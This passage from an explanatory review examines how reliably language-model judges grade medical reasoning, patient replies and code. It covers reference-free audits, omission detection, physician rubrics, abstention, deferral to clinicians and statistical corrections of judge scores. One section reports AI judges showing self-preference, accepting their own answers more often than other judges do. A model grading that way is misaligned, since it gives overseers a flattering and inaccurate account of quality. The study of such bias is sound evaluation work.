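Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, ran a similar test on UroReason, a dataset of 40 real patient cases from paediatric urology. For each case, a small Qwen3 model recommended the next clinical step and explained why. Two physicians then labelled each of the 305 segments of these explanations as correct, incorrect, inconclusive or partially true. Only segments labelled correct counted as trustworthy, and the rest counted as problematic. The published rates imply 160 trustworthy segments and 145 problematic ones.

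Eight models judged the segments without a reference. All of them accepted most of the trustworthy segments, but also most of the problematic ones. Specificity, the share of problematic segments rejected, ranged from 0.04 to 0.43 (the paper's summary gives 0.41 as the upper end). Qwen3-30B had the lowest, rejecting only 6 of 145. Of the segments it accepted, 52% were trustworthy, the same share as in the whole dataset, so its acceptance of a segment was no evidence that the segment was trustworthy. Of the segments Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted, 63% were trustworthy.

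The strict labels may be part of the problem. A cautious, noncommittal statement isn't false, and a judge may reasonably accept it, but Kohli and colleagues count it as a problem because it could still mislead a doctor.

Their alternative doesn't ask a model whether a segment is right. It asks whether the segment follows from the case and the earlier reasoning:

1. The method takes the case description as the first segment and divides the explanation into further segments.
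2. A language model looks at small sets of earlier segments and labels how each set relates to a later one. The set may entail it, weakly imply it, say nothing either way, or contradict it.
3. A fixed algorithm then works backwards from each segment. It needs at least one set of earlier segments that supports the segment, and every member of that set must itself trace back to the case.
4. A segment that passes is "supported". If it has some support but the chain breaks further back, it is "unsupported". If it has no usable support at all, it is an "orphan".

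In one case, a boy had enlarged veins in the scrotum and a narrowed urethral opening. The model's explanation favored reassurance without further imaging. A physician thought this was misdirected and wanted, among other things, an assessment of the boy's urine stream and follow-up imaging. The audit accepted the segment that identified the enlarged veins as relevant. It marked two claims about the narrowed opening and the boy's discomfort as orphans, and the recommendations that relied on such claims as unsupported.

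The table compares the audit with direct judging. Balanced F1 is the measure that Kohli and colleagues use. It is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and specificity, which stays low if either of them is low. The last column is the ordinary average of the two, which is 0.50 for a judge that guesses or accepts everything:

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced F1 | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
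| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, direct | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 4, direct | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-30B, direct | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Audit with Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Audit with GPT-OSS-120B | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Audit with Qwen3-30B | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

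The best version of the audit narrowly ranks first by balanced F1, and Kohli and colleagues conclude that the audit is more reliable. But it catches more problems mainly by rejecting far more segments overall, including nearly half of the trustworthy ones. By the ordinary average, GPT-OSS-120B barely improves with the audit and Gemma 4 gets worse. Only about 62% of the segments that the best audit accepts are trustworthy, roughly the same as for Claude's direct verdicts.

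The audit may reject so many good segments because doctors rely on general knowledge that isn't in the case. For example, it can mark a true statement about how a disease usually develops as an orphan. Across the four models that supplied the labels, the audit marked 38% to 46% of the medical segments as orphans, compared with 26% to 32% of the segments in a set of maths solutions.

The audit also checks only internal support, as Kohli and colleagues make clear. If an early claim is false, the audit may still accept everything that follows from it. In the headache case, it could find that the woman's symptoms support a diagnosis of migraine and that migraine supports the advice against a scan. It wouldn't detect the missing question about painkillers, because no segment mentions them.

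### Noticing what is missing

In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can tell when a chatbot's reply to a patient leaves out something important. They used three models (Llama 3.3 70B, the medical model OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini) and three scoring methods: a 3-point scale, a 5-point scale based on possible harm, and a checklist for each question.

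The judges were measured by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen complete reply a higher score than a randomly chosen incomplete one, with a tie counting as half. For example, suppose a judge gives two complete replies 5 and 3 points, and two incomplete replies 4 and 2 points. The complete reply scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect judge would have an AUC of 1.

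AUC doesn't depend on the judge's cutoff between complete and incomplete replies. This is useful because a judge can find more incomplete replies just by being stricter. When DeLucia and colleagues added examples and more detailed instructions to GPT-5 Mini's 3-point scale, the model caught 57% of the incomplete replies in one dataset instead of 39%. But its AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.58, so it had become stricter without getting better at telling complete replies from incomplete ones.

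The results were poor on both datasets:

- **MedExpert.** Clinicians wrote 108 questions about young adults' mental health and pregnancy care, and marked harmful omissions in 540 replies by five models. AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56.
- **HealthBench.** DeLucia and colleagues used 1,281 conversations from this larger benchmark. AUC ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, leaving out a checklist test that was circular.

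Judges this weak can't save clinicians time by sorting the replies first. To catch 90% of the incomplete replies, clinicians would still have to read 90% to 92% of all replies, about as many as if they read them in random order.

When a judge and a clinician both called a reply incomplete, they fully agreed on the reasons in only 24.6% of cases. In one example, the clinician objected that the reply didn't warn against lifting weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen. The judge wanted advice on when to seek help and a mention of conditions such as preeclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy). Both points may be worth making, but a study that compared only the verdicts would count this case as agreement. A developer who used the judge's comments to improve the chatbot would not fix the problem the clinician saw.

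Between 50% and 81% of the judges' false alarms concerned gaps that weren't essential. When judges passed an incomplete reply, they had not detected the omission 49% to 77% of the time. Listing what a reply leaves out is easy, but identifying which omissions could hurt this patient is hard and requires clinical judgment or a list from someone who has it.

### Rubrics written by physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, provides such lists. For each of its 5,000 health conversations, physicians wrote criteria for what a good reply should and shouldn't contain. Some criteria add points, and others subtract them for harmful or mistaken content. A model then checks whether a reply meets each criterion.

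A rubric for the headache conversation might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Does the chatbot's reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks how many days a month she takes painkillers | +5 | No |
| Says that a sudden, extremely severe headache needs emergency care | +5 | No |
| Gives a safe dose for any medicine it suggests | +3 | Yes |
| Suggests taking painkillers every day | −5 | No |

The reply earns 3 of 13 possible points. A physician has already decided which omissions matter, so the judge only has to check whether each item appears in the text. This is much closer to comparing a diagnosis with a known answer.

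Automated judges can classify medical answers much as physicians do. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, an LLM judge classified an AI system's answers to patients' questions about surgery, using the same categories as the physician reviewers. The judge agreed with the physicians on 93.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.85.

The benefit of a checklist depends on who writes it. When DeLucia and colleagues had judges write their own checklists for MedExpert, using two similar HealthBench questions as examples, the AUC was 0.50 or 0.51. With the physicians' checklists on HealthBench, it was 0.85 to 0.93, but this is the circular test mentioned above, since GPT-4.1 had used the same checklists to decide which replies were complete. The high figures therefore mainly show that different models apply a given checklist similarly. Relying on GPT-4.1's decisions also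 makes the other HealthBench results less certain than those on MedExpert, where clinicians marked the omissions themselves.

A rubric also depends on which physician writes it. In *CDTD-Agent*, 30 senior clinicians rated treatment recommendations for one patient with diabetes on eight criteria. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.05 to 0.77 depending on the criterion. A value near 0 means that one clinician's ratings are almost no help in predicting another's, and 1 means that all clinicians gave the same ratings. One case can't show how clinicians differ in general, but it suggests that agreement on one criterion is a poor guide to agreement on another.

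A high score on HealthBench shows that a reply contains what physicians wanted to see, not that the diagnosis is right. DeLucia and colleagues describe the conversations as synthetic, and where no real patient exists, there is no disease to confirm and nobody to follow up. A reply also gets no credit for a good idea that the rubric's author didn't think of.

A physician's approval of an answer doesn't guarantee that the supporting evidence is sound. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians rated 100 answers to real clinical questions. Their satisfaction didn't correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the literature that the answers cited.

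*AI Consilium*, a study of medical second opinions, shows how much a judge's scores may depend on whether it has a diagnosis to compare them with. Six physicians helped develop the judge by rating opinions on 110 cases. It then graded 3,040 final reports on another 190 cases, using eight criteria scored from 0 to 3. It was given the published diagnosis for only one criterion, the quality of the final conclusion, and 62.8% of its scores on that criterion were 0 or 1. Without the published diagnosis, it gave 90.4% of the reports full marks for coherent reasoning and 80.9% full marks for the list of possible diagnoses.

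Bokov and colleagues take this to mean that the models reason well but have trouble turning their reasoning into a sound conclusion. That may be true, since a report can list the right disease and then settle on another. But the same pattern would appear if the judge were more lenient when it couldn't see the answer. Regrading the conclusions with the published diagnosis hidden would help distinguish the two explanations. If the scores rose sharply, the high marks for reasoning would deserve less trust.

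### Physicians and AI judges on real cases

The largest comparison of physician and AI graders is *Physicians and artificial intelligence diverge in evaluating large language models on real clinical cases*, a multicentre study by Shi, Li, Yang and colleagues published in npj Digital Medicine in July 2026. According to Bokov and colleagues, more than 400 physicians rated the models' work on real, anonymised cases, and their ratings differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. With that many physicians, a few eccentric raters are unlikely to explain the difference.

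Bokov and colleagues also cite a study by Williams, Rutunda and colleagues from the same month, which compared five LLM judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some criteria, and combining the judges into a jury helped little. Bokov and colleagues conclude that researchers should validate a judge separately for each criterion, because a judge that agrees with physicians about factual completeness may not agree with them about safety.

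This advice is sensible, but agreement on a criterion shows only that the judge's ratings match the physicians' opinions. Follow-up is still needed to find out whether a patient could safely wait a month.

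## What can a judge do when it has no evidence to check?

A judge that can't run the program or follow up with the patient can abstain, which means giving no verdict because it has too little evidence. It can also pass the case to a person. If it gives verdicts anyway, researchers can correct its overall score for the errors it is known to make.

### Judges rarely abstain

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges abstain when their instructions allow it, in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*. Their benchmark, MedQADE, has 3,800 questions from a set of flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state exam. Each question is a sentence with something missing, such as the name of the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Five language models filled in the gaps, producing 19,000 answers. For 80% of the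 questions, no model reproduced the flashcard's answer word for word.

Ten physicians labelled the answers correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge. All ten graded the same 200 questions. Two physicians graded each remaining question, and the tenth physician added a rating when those two disagreed. The majority label served as the reference standard. Nine language models then graded every answer by the same criteria. Both the physicians and the models had the flashcard's answer as guidance.

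On the 200 shared questions, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physician majority. Physicians averaged 0.709 when each was compared with the majority of the other nine. GPT-5.4 Mini was the second-best judge at 0.616, and Gemma 3 4B was last at 0.327.

The judges were much less like the physicians in how often they abstained (in % of ratings):

| Rater | Easiest questions | Fairly easy | Fairly hard | Hardest |
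|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 2.7 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.9 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.3 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 7.5 |

Seven of the nine judges abstained in at most 0.51% of their evaluations. The other two, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, agreed least with the physicians. Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the majority on about 12% of the answers to the shared questions, and because it never abstained, a physician could not tell from its labels which answers to check.

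A judge that never abstained was not necessarily at fault, because it had the flashcard's answer and may often have had enough information to decide. The physicians' pattern is also partly circular, because they rated the difficulty themselves and probably called a question hard when they didn't know the answer. More abstention would help only if judges abstained on the answers they would otherwise misjudge, and Philipp and colleagues did not test whether they would.

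The study also tested for self-preference by comparing, for each answer, the verdict of the model that wrote it with the average verdict of judges from other model families. Four of the five models accepted their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than those judges did, while Qwen3-4B accepted its own 4 points less often. Judges were also more generous to answers from related models in five of six comparisons.

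Differences this large could change a ranking, since the two most accurate models answering the questions were only 9 points apart. But the comparison doesn't isolate self-preference, because a judge that is lenient with every model's answers would also appear to favour its own. Subtracting the judge's leniency towards unrelated models would separate self-preference from general leniency. The medical studies by Buckley's and Rouillard's groups found little sign of self-preference.

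### Making "insufficient" a verdict

Judges may abstain more readily if they can look for missing evidence. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested abstention in a life-simulation game. Judges assessed the game's characters on 32 criteria, such as whether a character follows through on a household request, and returned "pass", "fail" or "insufficient" for each.

A judge that read the log of a game session gave a pass or fail in 56% of cases, and one that could also search the log did so in 54%. For criteria about conflict, these rates fell to 19% and 22%, because characters seldom quarrelled on their own. A third judge joined the game as a family member and created the situations it needed, for example by asking a character to fetch a coffee. It gave a pass or fail in 92% of cases.

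The third judge also matched human labels 70% of the time, against 33% and 40% for the other two. This comparison counts every "insufficient" as a mismatch, so it penalises a judge for abstaining even when the log lacked the evidence.

All three judges used GPT-5.4 Mini, which never abstained on MedQADE. The tasks differ in many ways, but a model can probably detect that a log contains no quarrel more easily than it can detect a gap in its medical knowledge. Ryu and colleagues did not test code or diagnoses. A similar rule for code could require a verdict of "insufficient" whenever no test covers the behaviour in question. For a diagnosis, it could require that verdict when the record lacks the result that would distinguish between the two most likely diseases.

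### A code judge that withholds its guesses

Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026), in *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, looked for a sign of missing evidence that doesn't depend on the judge's own assessment. They started from *MARCH* (2026), a method for checking a model's answer against retrieved documents, and applied it to pairs of programs, one correct and one faulty. The method uses three agents:

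1. The *solver* reads the problem and one program, and forms an opinion about whether the program is correct.
2. The *proposer* breaks this opinion into separate claims that can be checked.
3. The *checker* assesses each claim from the problem and the program, without seeing the solver's reasoning, so it can't just repeat it.

The agents do this for both programs, and the program with more surviving claims wins.

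Suppose one program is ChatGPT's list function and the other sorts correctly. The proposer's questions are whether each program finds the common elements and whether it removes duplicates. Both answers are yes for both programs. Evidence can support a choice only if it differs between the programs, so the result is a tie however careful the checking is.

Aly and colleagues found that the proposer had asked the same questions about both programs in 76.6% of comparisons, and they conclude that the answers couldn't distinguish the programs. This is slightly too strong, because the question "Is the returned list sorted?" has a different correct answer for each program. But to answer it correctly, the checker must work out what the last line does by reading the code, without running it. The checker accepted 80.7% of the claims it was given.

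Aly and colleagues therefore added a gate that compares the two lists of questions before the checker runs, and withholds the comparison if the lists are identical. These are the results on CodeJudgeBench (in %), where a tie counts as wrong:

| Difficulty | Same model asked directly | Three agents, no gate | Comparisons the gate keeps | Three agents, on those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94.3 | 28.7 | 62.5 | 43.5 |
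| Medium | 75.0 | 21.2 | 54.3 | 35.4 |
| Hard | 45.1 | 13.5 | 37.9 | 28.9 |
| All | 73.4 | 20.7 | 50.6 | 36.9 |

The gate raises accuracy by leaving out comparisons that the agents mostly get wrong, without improving any verdict. In 1,000 comparisons, the agents choose correctly 207 times without the gate. With it, they answer 506 and get 187 right. The 494 withheld comparisons therefore contain only about 20 correct choices, or 4%, so the gate is good at finding cases that the agents can't decide. It needs no labelled answers or extra model calls.

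But most of the agents' failures are ties, which a developer could see without a gate. Even on the comparisons the gate keeps, accuracy is 36.9%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing and half the accuracy of asking the same model directly. The study doesn't show that splitting a verdict into claims helps judge code, or that different questions are good ones. The judges were also small, with 8 or 14 billion parameters. Aly and colleagues call the gate a partial repair.

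### Abstaining to keep errors below a limit

A developer can set a limit on wrong verdicts and have the judge abstain often enough to stay below it. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) does this for judges of factual answers. The judge first gives a verdict from memory. If the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false" are too close, it searches the web and tries again. If they are still too close, it abstains.

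To decide what counts as too close, the researchers use questions with known answers. They choose the cutoffs that let the judge answer as often as possible while keeping an upper confidence bound on its error rate below the limit. Even if the judge makes no errors, it takes 59 accepted verdicts to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

With the error limit set at 20%, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge could answer only 7% of the questions in one dataset from memory, but 82% when it could also search. With the limit at 5%, it abstained on almost all of the questions. Error rates stayed at or below the limit on average in every setting tested. However, the strict guarantee applies to cutoffs fixed in advance, and trying many cutoffs weakens it unless the researchers apply a further correction.

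The guarantee also applies only to cases like those used to set the cutoffs. A developer who sets them using easy programs can't expect the same error rate on hard ones.

### Passing the case to a person

A judge may abstain because it needs a missing result or because it needs an expert to interpret the results it has. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) separated these two needs in models that diagnose patients. They gave the models 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence on each of 50 synthetic patients. Without being told how much evidence remained, the models could diagnose the patient, ask for one more piece of evidence or hand the case to a clinician.

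The three models, versions of Qwen, Gemini and GPT, did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. Even after all the evidence had been revealed, Qwen asked for more in half of the cases, Gemini in 6% and GPT in 2%. Whether a system asks for more evidence may therefore depend more on the model than on the patient. Yang and Wu studied systems that diagnose, but a judge that has to choose between the same actions could well have the same problem.

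When experts have time for only some cases, the judge's stated confidence can be a poor guide to which ones to send them. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra predicted the rolls of weighted dice from descriptions. Its stated confidence was about 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information, and about 15 when its predictions were almost perfect.

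Lail distinguishes a judge's uncertainty about what experts think from disagreement among the experts. More expert opinions reduce the uncertainty but can't remove the disagreement. For instance, two psychiatrists may differ about whether a patient has depression, and a third opinion won't necessarily settle it.

Lail's method treats the judge's prediction as equivalent to some number of expert opinions, estimated from past labels. Suppose a judge predicts that 70% of experts would accept a diagnosis, and its predictions are worth five opinions. That counts as 3.5 opinions for the diagnosis and 1.5 against. If four real experts then reject it, the estimated share who would accept it falls to 3.5 out of 9, or 39%. The method sends experts the cases where further opinions should most reduce the uncertainty in this estimate.

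In a test on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, this method removed 83% more error than choosing cases by the judge's total uncertainty, for the same number of labels. But Lail acknowledges that a rule that simply chose the cases with the fewest labels did about as well. Until someone tests the method on code or diagnoses, the simpler rule seems the better default.

Handing a case over can also change what the expert does. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 American clinicians how they would treat hospital patients with acute breathing failure, using 45 written cases based on real patients. An AI system predicted whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The analysis covers the conditions whose predictions the researchers had marked for withholding,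 nearly always because the prediction was wrong.

Clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI, but only 50% of the time when they saw the AI's wrong predictions. When the system instead displayed a message that it was deferring to them, their accuracy partly recovered, but they failed to give needed treatment more often than clinicians working without AI. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this.

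The test favored the system because the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. Without those diagnoses, a real system would miss some of its errors. Li and colleagues suggest first running medical judges in a "silent mode", in which they grade real cases but clinicians don't see the verdicts. This can show which cases a judge would pass on, but not how clinicians would respond.

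### Correcting the total

A developer may only want to know what share of a system's outputs is correct, and can then use a biased judge if the size of its errors is known. The earlier equation for the share of outputs that a judge accepts was p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ), where q₁ is the judge's sensitivity, q₀ its specificity and θ the true share of correct outputs. Collecting the terms with θ gives

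p = (q₁ + q₀ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues adapted it for LLM judges. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of a coding agent's patches, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. The true share of correct patches is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. Out of 1,000 patches, about 727 would then be correct. The judge would accept about 691 of those and 109 of the 273 wrong ones, for a total of 800, which matches the 80% acceptance rate.

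The denominator is the difference between how often the judge accepts correct outputs and how often it accepts wrong ones. If this difference is small, p hardly depends on θ, and a slight error in p becomes a large error in the corrected share. Some of the judges described earlier show how quickly this happens:

| Judge | Sensitivity + specificity − 1 | Effect on θ of a one-point error in p |
|---|---|---|
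| The judge in this example | 0.55 | 1.8 points |
| GPT-4-turbo on Java functions | 0.22 | 4.5 points |
| GPT-4-turbo on Python functions | 0.11 | 9 points |
| Qwen3-30B on UroReason | about 0 | No usable estimate |

Qwen3-30B's acceptance rate would be about the same whatever the true share was.

Sensitivity and specificity must come from a sample of outputs with trusted labels, which adds its own uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected share:

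```text
         p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁
Var(θ) = -------------------------------------------------------
                           (q₁ + q₀ − 1)²
```

Here n is the number of outputs the judge graded, m₁ is the number of labelled outputs that are correct, and m₀ is the number that are wrong. In the patch example, even if n is very large, labelling 100 correct and 100 wrong patches leaves a 95% confidence interval from roughly 65% to 80%.

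The labelled sample needs enough correct outputs and enough faulty ones. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For one film dataset, specificity rested on only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected values were below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) warns about a judge that misses most faults in customer-service transactions. If such a judge reports no faults, nobody can tell how many there are without human labels.

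A judge's measured error rates can be used to correct its results only if they also hold for the outputs under test. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two comments on a scientific paper made a similar point. Its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968 on 164 labelled pairs, and the researchers used these figures to correct results for 65,704 pairs. Some of those pairs matched comments from two human reviewers, and the labelled sample had no pairs of that kind, so the paper calls the transfer plausible but untested. Judges on CodeJudgeBench were less accurate on programs written by a stronger model, so a correction based on an older coding agent's patches may fail for its successor.

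The Rogan–Gladen estimate stays accurate when only the share of correct outputs differs between the labelled sample and the test set. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied that share in the labelled sample from 30% to 70% and left the test set unchanged. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed within 0.7 points of the truth on average, while the paper's own method was off by up to 14 points.

Prediction-powered inference combines judge scores with trusted labels without dividing by that small difference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives one version:

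estimate = share correct in the labelled sample + λ × (share the judge accepts in the test set − share it accepts in the labelled sample)

Suppose engineers label 200 patches and find that 70% are correct. The judge accepts 78% of those patches and 80% of 10,000 others by the same agent. With λ = 1, the estimate is 70 + (80 − 78) = 72%. The method chooses λ to reduce the variance, so if the judge is useless, λ is near 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the engineers' labels.

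Prediction-powered inference needs a new labelled sample for each new agent, while the Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse one as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues also show that prediction-powered inference can be biased if the labelled sample and the test set have different shares of correct outputs.

Both methods assume the trusted labels are correct. If the labels are physicians' opinions, the corrected figure estimates how many diagnoses those physicians would accept.
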